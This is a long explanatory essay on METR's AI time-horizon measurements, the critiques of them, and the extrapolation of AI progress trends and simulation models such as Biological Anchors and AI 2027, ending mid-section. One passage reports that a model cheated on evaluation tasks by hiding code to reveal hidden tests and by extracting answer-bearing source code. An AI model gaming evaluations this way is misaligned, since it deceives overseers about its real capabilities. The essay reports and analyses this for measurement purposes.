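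This noise arose because the suite had too few hard tasks for the improved models, so sceptics can't use it as evidence of slow progress. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above the central estimate for GPT-5, which came out six months earlier.

As models approach the edge of the suite, METR's choices about the analysis also matter more. Until 3 March 2026 its software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made the fitted curves slightly too flat. For a strong model, whose 50% point lies near the longest tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% further out. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. (The January values above still include it.)

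The post that explains this mistake, by METR (2026), also tests other choices. Some of its results for Opus 4.6 are:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| The same, pretending that it passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Only the tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
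| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is the strangest, since better results produce a lower horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person seconds or minutes. Such failures would be almost impossible under a steep logistic curve, so including them flattens the fitted curve and moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and the horizon is shorter. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data and got 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit uses the same slope for every model and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

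The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one task and succeeded in a quarter to a half of its attempts at three others. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of these four tasks and in 86% of its attempts at the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks that the gain is real and that a few tasks can move a horizon by hours.

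The adjustment for human times is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose true length was overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. But METR can't rule out an effect of zero, or one as large as 60%.

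Most of these alternatives lower the horizons of recent models, though they generally stay within METR's published intervals. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that another reasonable change, taking failed human attempts into account, raises horizons by 28–47%. A person who gives up after six hours has provided some evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR leaves these attempts out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length.

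### Models that break the rules

By the summer of 2026, METR's results also depended on how it counted cheating. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

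Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if METR leaves those runs out. Each treatment would give a different horizon, and none is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which METR doesn't know, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR said its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on this choice and on how well it had detected the cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, but this caveat is a reason to doubt any precise figure and has little obvious benefit for OpenAI.

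### Were the humans too slow?

The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to METR's choice of human baseliners and to how it paid them. Slow baseliners can inflate a model's time horizon. If METR's contractors take eight hours on a task that an expert finishes in two, a model that can only just do the task appears to have an eight-hour horizon. Hourly pay can also inflate the horizon, because people paid by the hour gain nothing by hurrying unless they also get a bonus for speed.

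METR asks its baseliners, the contractors it times on its tasks, to work as fast as they can. But it accepts that their times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because they lack the background that people have in their own jobs. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. METR's post on limitations adds that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than the baseliners.

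Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that the expected gap between a generally skilled programmer and a specialist in the relevant area was as much as tenfold. At tenfold, Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon would be 72 minutes of a specialist's time. This is a strong objection to using the horizon to measure what AI can do for an expert team. It matters much less for the trend, because a tenfold error on every task would shrink every model's horizon by the same factor.

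### Do the tasks resemble real work?

*The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, concedes that some of METR's graph makes sense but denies that it means very much. One reason to agree is that the graph ranks tasks by how long they take people, which may not match how hard they are for a machine. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success. The METR author who reports this finding doesn't know the reason for it, and METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty.

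METR argues that the proxy works well enough over a wide range, since models have clearly improved enormously since GPT-2 whether its horizon was half a second or three seconds. But this argument covers only the kinds of task in the suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and using computers through a screen, and found similar exponential trends. Horizons in mathematics were about as long as in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. METR's post on limitations puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

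Even within software, the suite leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Real tasks often have unclear goals, depend on other people or require knowledge of a project's history. METR calls such tasks "messy". Witkin stresses that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. METR's own paper also found that messiness lowers performance. METR uses clean tasks because they are fair to both people and machines, and because a program can grade them.

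Automatic grading can also overstate the abilities of AI agents, because code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, for example if it is hard to read or breaks their conventions. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by tests alone. METR again limits its claim, saying outright that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

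The gap between performance on tests and performance at work may also grow, because METR's tasks, like most benchmark tasks, can be graded, and gradable tasks are the easiest for laboratories to train on. An author at METR accepts that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones laboratories train on, which is hard.

METR has begun to test other kinds of work. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). A wider update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's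 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results support the sceptics' view that strong performance on gradable tasks need not carry over to tasks that require judgement. They don't show that models' judgement has stopped improving, because showing that would require giving successive models the same test. Being useful to METR's staff is also a demanding standard, which many human designs would presumably not meet.

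### Is 50% too low a bar?

Critics often object to the 50% threshold because a worker who failed at half of their assignments would not keep their job for long. METR's author agrees that some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot. For other work, a system that fails half the time can still be very useful.

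Whether delegating a task to an AI saves time depends partly on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and an AI has a 50% chance of completing it successfully. If checking takes one hour and the person does the whole task when the AI fails, delegating takes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours, which saves three. If checking takes five hours, the average is nine hours, so it would be quicker not to use the AI. In general, delegating saves time only when checking takes less than *p* × *t*, where *p* is the AI's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. This ignores the time spent on instructions and any damage from errors that the check misses.

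The success threshold matters less for measuring progress. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success and expects the same at higher thresholds, but it can't yet test this. The two trends are not fully independent, since both are calculated from the same two-parameter curve.

### Which claims survive

Comparisons between models are much more reliable than any single horizon. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

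The gain is large even on a very cautious reading of the intervals. The top of the range for GPT-4 is 6.9 minutes, and the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6, less than three years later, is 5.3 hours, about 46 times as long. Errors of the kinds METR has reported could not account for all of that gain on these tasks.

An error that grows with task length would distort the trend, though. Suppose METR is right about one-minute tasks, but the tasks it rates at eight hours really take people four. Progress from a one-minute to an eight-hour measured horizon would then be 7.9 doublings instead of 8.9, so the true doubling time would be about 13% longer than the measured one. If the whole error arises between one hour and eight hours, progress over that range would be two doublings instead of three, and the true doubling time would be 50% longer. The long-run pace is therefore fairly secure, but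 a claim that progress has recently sped up is less so, because it rests on the tasks with the fewest measured human times. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a related bias that ErnestScribbler raises but could not test.

The horizon doesn't show how long a job AI can take over. The curve for Opus 4.6 puts its chance of success above 50% on any task in METR's suite that takes a person less than twelve hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, newer agents succeeded only 35% of the time on research tasks inside the company that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents, tasks and scoring all differ, but the comparison shows how risky it is to assume that a horizon measured on METR's suite applies in a workplace.

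It isn't clear what a time horizon would mean for much longer tasks. Most projects that take a person months involve other people, but no task in METR's version 1.1 suite requires the AI to deal with a human over several exchanges. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager. METR's author says that the current tasks don't determine which interpretation is right.

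## How far can a trend in AI performance be extended?

Trends in AI performance have been a fairly good guide to the next year or so, but they are a much poorer guide to the date of AGI, because forecasters have to extend them through many more doublings, to a level that nobody knows how to set. Forecasters also have to choose which period of data to use, what shape of curve to fit, and what value counts as AGI. Forecasts based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability, show how much these choices change the date.

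### Which stretch of data?

The horizon's doubling time depends heavily on the year the data start. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times in this table, and the growth figures follow from them.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 330 times |
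| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 5,000 times |

After three years, the fastest of these rates gives a horizon about a hundred times as long as the slowest. Reports sometimes confuse the rates. Newsroom America, for example, attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart, which showed seven.

Fitting a trend to a long period averages out more noise, but it gives weight to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had horizons of less than ten seconds. METR also had to take their values from its old task suite. A short period reflects current methods better but contains few models. Version 1.1 of the suite covers only 11 record-setting models since 2023, and METR gives no uncertainty range for its 89-day estimate.

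Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. Version 1.1 lowered the estimate of GPT-4's time horizon and raised GPT-5's, and both changes make the trend steeper.

The steeper line since 2024 could be a new rate, a one-off gain or noise. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal compares the AI trend to Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which has had many stretches of above- or below-average growth. Anyone who starts the data in 2024 because the line looks steeper from there risks selecting a temporary burst of growth.

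The case for a one-off gain rests on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. A laboratory that uses 1% of its computing power for this can increase that amount fiftyfold while raising its total by only about half. Once reinforcement learning uses half of the total, its share of computing power can't grow much faster than the total. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* therefore predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, although its author's median estimate is still three years to AGI.

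Release dates can also make progress look faster than it was. Titotal cites a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its initial training, while xAI reportedly took one month with Grok 3. If the delay shrinks from seven months to one, two models released 24 months apart were finished 30 months apart, so progress looks 25% faster than it was. If labs now hold their best models back for longer, the public trend understates progress.

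### What later data show

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 17 record-setting models up to December 2025. The best-fitting line with one bend rises by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch compared it with a straight line on many resampled versions of the data, using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to be noise, though Epoch did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth.

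Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured the curve's error over the next six months, then repeated the test with later dates. On the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics scores, the most accurate approach was to fit separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to earlier models. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate.

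Epoch's fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and laboratories have not trained models for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers.

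The cause of the change in pace is less certain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another forum post, dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model trained to reason in this way, did not appear until September, and several models without such reasoning fit the faster trend. Epoch can date the ECI's bend only to between March 2023 and August 2024.

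So far, the pace has not fallen back. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the ECI record has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. By a rough calculation from Epoch's figures, the record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. For public models, the evidence therefore favours one lasting increase in speed around 2024 over a temporary boost or continual acceleration.

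METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic has been improving its AI about twice as fast since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The underlying index is Anthropic's own. Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* gives METR's estimate for it as 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a wider spread under other methods. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and no change in the rate of improvement. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain, but outsiders can't test them, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

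### A curve that reaches infinity

On a plain exponential curve, the doubling time *T* stays constant. A horizon that starts at *H0* grows as

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T).

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* assigned about 40% probability to one such curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The published description of the curve was in words, and titotal derived the equation.

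Let *a* be the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The doublings take T, T(1 − a), T(1 − a)² and so on. Adding up this geometric series gives the time needed for *n* doublings:

t = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a.

Solving for *n* gives

n = ln(1 − at/T) / ln(1 − a),

and since the horizon after *n* doublings is H0 × 2^n,

H(t) = H0 × (1 − at/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a)).

The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows as the bracket shrinks. When t = T/a, the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With the model's central values of T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, that happens after 45 months. This time does not depend on *H0*, because infinitely many ever-shorter doublings fit into 45 months from any starting value. When a Reddit user changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, its most likely date for a "superhuman coder" was still mid-2026.

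The table compares the two curves from a start of 15 minutes.

| Months from start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 14 | 2.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 220 hours | 19 billion hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

Early data can't distinguish an exponential curve from a superexponential one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the measured 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, 14 months later. That is close to the superexponential curve's value of 2.9 hours, but a plain exponential with a doubling time of 3.9 months would fit equally well. METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements.

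A curve that reaches infinity can still be a useful approximation over a limited range, and *AI 2027* switches to another method once the horizon passes a threshold. But the curve strongly affects the forecast before it reaches infinity. Raising the required horizon from 250 hours to 20,000 hours delays the date by 28 months on the plain exponential in the table, but by less than eight months on the superexponential. A forecaster who chooses the superexponential has therefore largely assumed that even a very demanding target is close.

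The team's main argument for the curve was that longer tasks may require fewer new skills. A week-long project can be much more complex than an hour's work, but a year-long project may need few abilities that a week-long one doesn't. Titotal doubts that this holds even for people, and thinks it less likely to hold for AI because training data contain many more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. The team also considered the idea that an AI able to do anything a human can should have an infinite horizon, but doubted that it applied under METR's definition. METR scores a system's success rate rather than comparing it with a person's, and success rates for both people and AI may keep falling as tasks get longer. Neither argument supports the specific 10% figure.

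### Many curves fit the same points

Titotal then fitted two curves to the 11 points in METR's data at the time. One was the superexponential above, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter. The other, which he calls "quadexp", also accelerates but never becomes infinite. Each has three adjustable parameters, and titotal found the difference in fit negligible. Yet the superexponential gives an infinite horizon by 2030, while the quadexp gives one of a few months.

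In mid-2025 he also drew six curves, without endorsing any of them. Each came with an argument for trusting some data points over others, and he read off when each would reach two possible thresholds for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | 80% horizon of 1.5 months | 80% horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
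| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

The 80% horizon was about three hours in April 2026, so the two fastest of these curves have clearly missed their mid-2026 dates. The long-run exponential was too slow, since a seven-month doubling time would have taken Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes to only one hour by then. The data still don't rule out the quadexp or the exponential at the 2024–2025 pace, which reach the 1.5-month threshold two years apart.

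### Why the ceiling stays hidden

The last curve in titotal's set follows a common objection, that nothing grows exponentially for ever. A logistic curve starts like an exponential, bends halfway to its ceiling and then levels off. For a ceiling *K*, a growth rate *r* and a bend at time *m*, its equation is

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

Long before the bend, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the equation reduces to

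H(t) ≈ K e^(−rm) × e^(rt).

Well before its midpoint *m*, a logistic curve with ceiling *K* and growth rate *r* is almost exponential. The rate *r* and the product K e^(−rm) can be estimated from this early data, but *K* alone can't. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later gives almost the same early curve.

Suppose AI time horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of ten hours. That curve is only 2.4% below a pure exponential when the exponential reaches 15 minutes, and only 9% below when the exponential reaches one hour. The uncertainty in METR's horizon estimates is many times larger than either gap.

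Titotal shows the same problem with scores from METR's RE-Bench tasks. When he fitted the ceiling to the data, the best fit implied that AI had almost reached its maximum score already, which he did not believe. *AI 2027* assumes a ceiling of 2.0, a third above its estimate of 1.5 for the best human. It reports that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 give much the same forecast, but all of those are above the human score, and with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never match the best human.

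A sceptic who expects the trend to level off will probably be right eventually, but can't tell from the trend when that will happen. A proponent can't use a good exponential fit as evidence that the trend won't level off. Both need to identify something that will run short, such as money, chips or training data, and estimate when.

### Where is the finishing line?

The thresholds of 1.5 months and 10 years in titotal's table come from two forecasters who worked on the *AI 2027* model. Both were predicting an AI that does an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its human engineers. One forecaster chose ten years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks as a guide to real work.

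In working hours, 1.5 months is about 250 hours and ten years is about 20,000. Suppose the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in April 2026, in line with Todd's rounded figure. The number of doublings still needed is

log₂(250 / 3.1) ≈ 6.3 for 1.5 months, and

log₂(20,000 / 3.1) ≈ 12.7 for ten years.

Multiplying by the doubling time gives these dates:

| Doubling time | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
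| 89 days, METR's rate since 2024 | autumn 2027 | May 2029 |
| 4.2 months, close to METR's rate since 2023 | mid-2028 | September 2030 |
| 7 months, METR's original long-run rate | December 2029 | September 2033 |

All six dates come from the same measured horizon and the same kind of curve. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, changing only the threshold moves the date by more than two years.

Errors in the starting value matter less. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or five months at the 4.2-month rate and eight at the seven-month rate. The required success rate has a larger effect. In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. A forecaster who requires 50% success instead of 80% therefore needs 2.3 fewer doublings, which brings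 the date forward by 10 to 16 months.

No data connect either threshold to the arrival of a superhuman coder. Even the lower threshold is about eight times as long as the longest tasks in version 1.1, the suite METR was using in April 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added far longer tasks, but measuring longer horizons would not show which length marks a superhuman coder. An AI that could do all of an AI company's coding might still fall well short of AGI. Forecasting AGI from this trend therefore also requires an argument about how, and how quickly, AI would gain the remaining abilities.

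### When does an extrapolation deserve trust?

A curve should predict data that the forecaster did not use to fit it, and METR's horizon allows a simple test of this. In early 2025, a forecaster could have started from the 56 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon and applied either METR's seven-month doubling time for the whole series or its 3.5-month doubling time for 2024–2025. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the slower rate would have given a horizon of about 2.9 hours and the faster rate about 8.9 hours. METR's estimate for that model is about twelve hours, and most of the alternative analyses give between five and nine, so the faster rate clearly did better.

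The slower rate was the more cautious choice in early 2025, and METR's paper offered a good reason for it. With the shortest tasks excluded, growth in 2023–2025 matched the rate since 2019 to within 11%. The evidence of a speed-up in 2024 came from about six models. A careful analyst could easily have treated the speed-up as noise and made a forecast that was much too low.

Todd says he made a version of this mistake. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow rates, but progress continued at the fast rate. He later joined a panel of forecasters, most of whom expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. AI reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still looked on track in October. The best reply to sceptics who dismiss extrapolation altogether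 is that people with plausible reasons to expect a slowdown have often forecast less accurately than someone who simply extended the recent trend.

That record supports forecasts of a year or two. A horizon that doubles every 4.2 months doubles about four times in 18 months, but reaching the thresholds above would take another six to thirteen doublings. Epoch's main test covered only six months at a time. The successful forecasts were also for tasks that a program can grade. Naam argues that the length of real research tasks that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

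A complicated curve should also predict new data better than a simple one. For the time horizon, the natural baseline is an exponential with a constant doubling time. Titotal counts at least six parameters in a simplified version of the *AI 2027* superexponential that includes AI's effect on research, which is far too many to estimate from 11 points. METR refused to fit anything more elaborate than an exponential to its data, and titotal agrees with that decision. In Epoch's tests, accelerating curves did beat a single straight line on three of four measures, so they deserve some weight, but two straight lines did at least as well.

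Finally, a forecaster needs a causal reason for the trend to continue. Todd's reason is that four sources of progress will keep working through 2028: initial training, reinforcement learning, more computing power when a model answers, and better software around the model. Forecasters can check this as time passes, and he thinks all four have held up so far. Growth could slow because reinforcement learning's share of computing power is limited, or speed up because AI increasingly helps with AI research. According to Rodriguez, METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to this help, but Thomas points out that Anthropic's methods, data and organisation may have changed over the same period. To get a date from these opposing causes, a forecaster has to estimate how strong each one is and how they interact.

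## Do simulation models of AI progress add evidence?

A simulation model adds almost no evidence of its own about when AGI will arrive, because its dates follow from its input estimates. It can still show what those estimates imply together and which of them affect the dates most. The two best-known models of AI timelines both contained serious errors, which made the date later in Biological Anchors (2020) and earlier in the model that accompanied *AI 2027*.

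### How a simulation produces a date

Every such model contains a rule that turns inputs into a date. Where the modeller is unsure of an input, they enter a range and say how likely each value is. In a process called Monte Carlo sampling, the computer draws a value for every input at random, applies the rule and records the date. It repeats this thousands of times, and the recorded dates form the forecast. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, for example, summarises 10,000 draws from a model of AI automation by the researcher Tom Davidson.

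In a very simple model, the time left equals the number of doublings still needed times the doubling time. Suppose a modeller thinks that 6 to 13 doublings remain and that each takes 3 to 7 months. The answer must then fall between 18 and 91 months, and the simulation shows how the possible answers are distributed within that range. Running more draws makes the chart smoother but adds no information about the doubling time. If 10 doublings remain and each really takes 12 months, the true answer is 120 months, to which the simulation assigned zero probability.

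Three checks help to judge a model of this kind:

- Verification means checking that the code does what the modeller's description says it does.
- Validation means checking the model against the world. One way is a backcast, which runs the model backwards to see whether it reproduces what has already happened.
- Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to find out which of them decide the answer.

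A simulation model can have bug-free code and still rely on bad guesses, and it can fit past data for the wrong reasons, so no single check is enough.

### Biological Anchors: sound premises, late date

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast the arrival of transformative AI, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The blogger Scott Alexander explained her method in *Biological Anchors*. It starts from the amount of computation that a human brain does, and has four steps:

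1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable neural network with the methods of 2020. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.
2. Lower this requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Estimate how much computation developers will be able to buy each year, given the price of chips and their willingness to spend.
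4. Find the year in which the available computation overtakes the requirement.

Nobody knew how much computation training transformative AI would require, so Cotra used several estimates, which she called "anchors", and weighted them by plausibility. Some started from the brain's computing capacity and assumed the AI would have to plan anywhere from seconds to years ahead. Another was based on the computation that all animal brains have performed over evolutionary history. The combined forecast had a median of about 2050.

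Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra got the hard parts right, since AI did improve largely because developers used far more computation, and progress has been fairly smooth. But he thinks her date is about twenty years too late, and he blames the growth rates. His figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's, with Epoch AI's data. In the table, "effective compute" is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

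| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Actual growth was about three times the expected growth every year. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 and computation for only 1.3. (Crox himself reports a wider gap for Davidson's model, with 2.5 times expected and about 12 times observed.)

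Alexander puts the distance that AI had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. If effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, covering that distance takes

12 / log₁₀(g) years.

If growth is 3.6 times a year, the requirement is met 21.6 years after 2020, in late 2041. If growth is 10.7 times a year, it is met after 11.7 years, in late 2031. This calculation leaves out most of Cotra's model, including the spread across anchors, so it doesn't reproduce her median. But it shows why the growth rate mattered much more than the choice of anchor. Using the wrong growth rate moves the date by ten years, while a tenfold error in the requirement moves it by less than two. Many critics focused on the anchors, which were strange, but Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the result.

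Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models from between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain per year. Cotra lowered this figure because she reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but not on a transformative system that nobody has built. Alexander argues that the original figure was already too low, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements, while progress at the frontier of AI was much faster. On his account, Cotra's adjustment made the estimate even less accurate. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones.

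The 3.0 in the table is also an estimate. Researchers infer algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most computation, researchers will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to computation, and their estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. The estimate will be too high if those developers use the least computation.

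Alexander says that correcting this one input would have brought Cotra very close to today's forecasts, and that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But in Crox's own account, Epoch's growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from his assumption that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which cut the computation needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000. He admits that this percentage is hard to ground in data, so the updated model's agreement with other forecasts of about 2030 depends a good deal on a new guess.

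None of the criticisms Alexander reviews concerns Cotra's code, so verification was not the problem. On validation, Epoch's data show that the growth inputs were wrong, but nobody can test the estimated compute requirement until someone builds transformative AI. Cotra's median is "twenty years too late" only relative to current forecasts. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, the median will look accurate, but a second error must have cancelled the error in the growth inputs.

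The model's sensitivity analysis could have been better, even with what people knew in 2020. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered and gave readers a tool for changing them. But Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she had entered core inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges. Her forecast was therefore too narrow, and gave dates as early as today's median less than a 10% chance. The blogger nostalgebraist had already noticed that the elaborate model depended mainly on one or two numbers. He thought the most important was Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

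Biological Anchors relies on guesses, as readers who dismissed it said. But a bad guess can make a forecast date too late as easily as too early, so the guesswork was no reason to conclude, as some of them did, that there was nothing to worry about.

### The two methods behind AI 2027

The *AI 2027* timelines model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, a nearer target than Cotra's. Its main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, used two methods.

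The first, time-horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes:

1. Choose how the horizon grows. Each forecaster put roughly equal weight on exponential growth and on the superexponential curve with doublings that shrink by 10%, and a little weight on slower growth.
2. Calculate when the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster equates with a superhuman coder.
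3. Add some months for making the system fast and cheap.
4. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

The authors preferred the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on METR's RE-Bench tasks, matching the best human, and then extends the time horizon to about half a month. Next, it adds time for a series of "gaps" between well-specified tasks and the real job, such as coping with larger and more complex software. The central estimates for these gaps total about two years. Finally, it applies the same allowance for AI's help with research. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second.

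### What titotal found in the code

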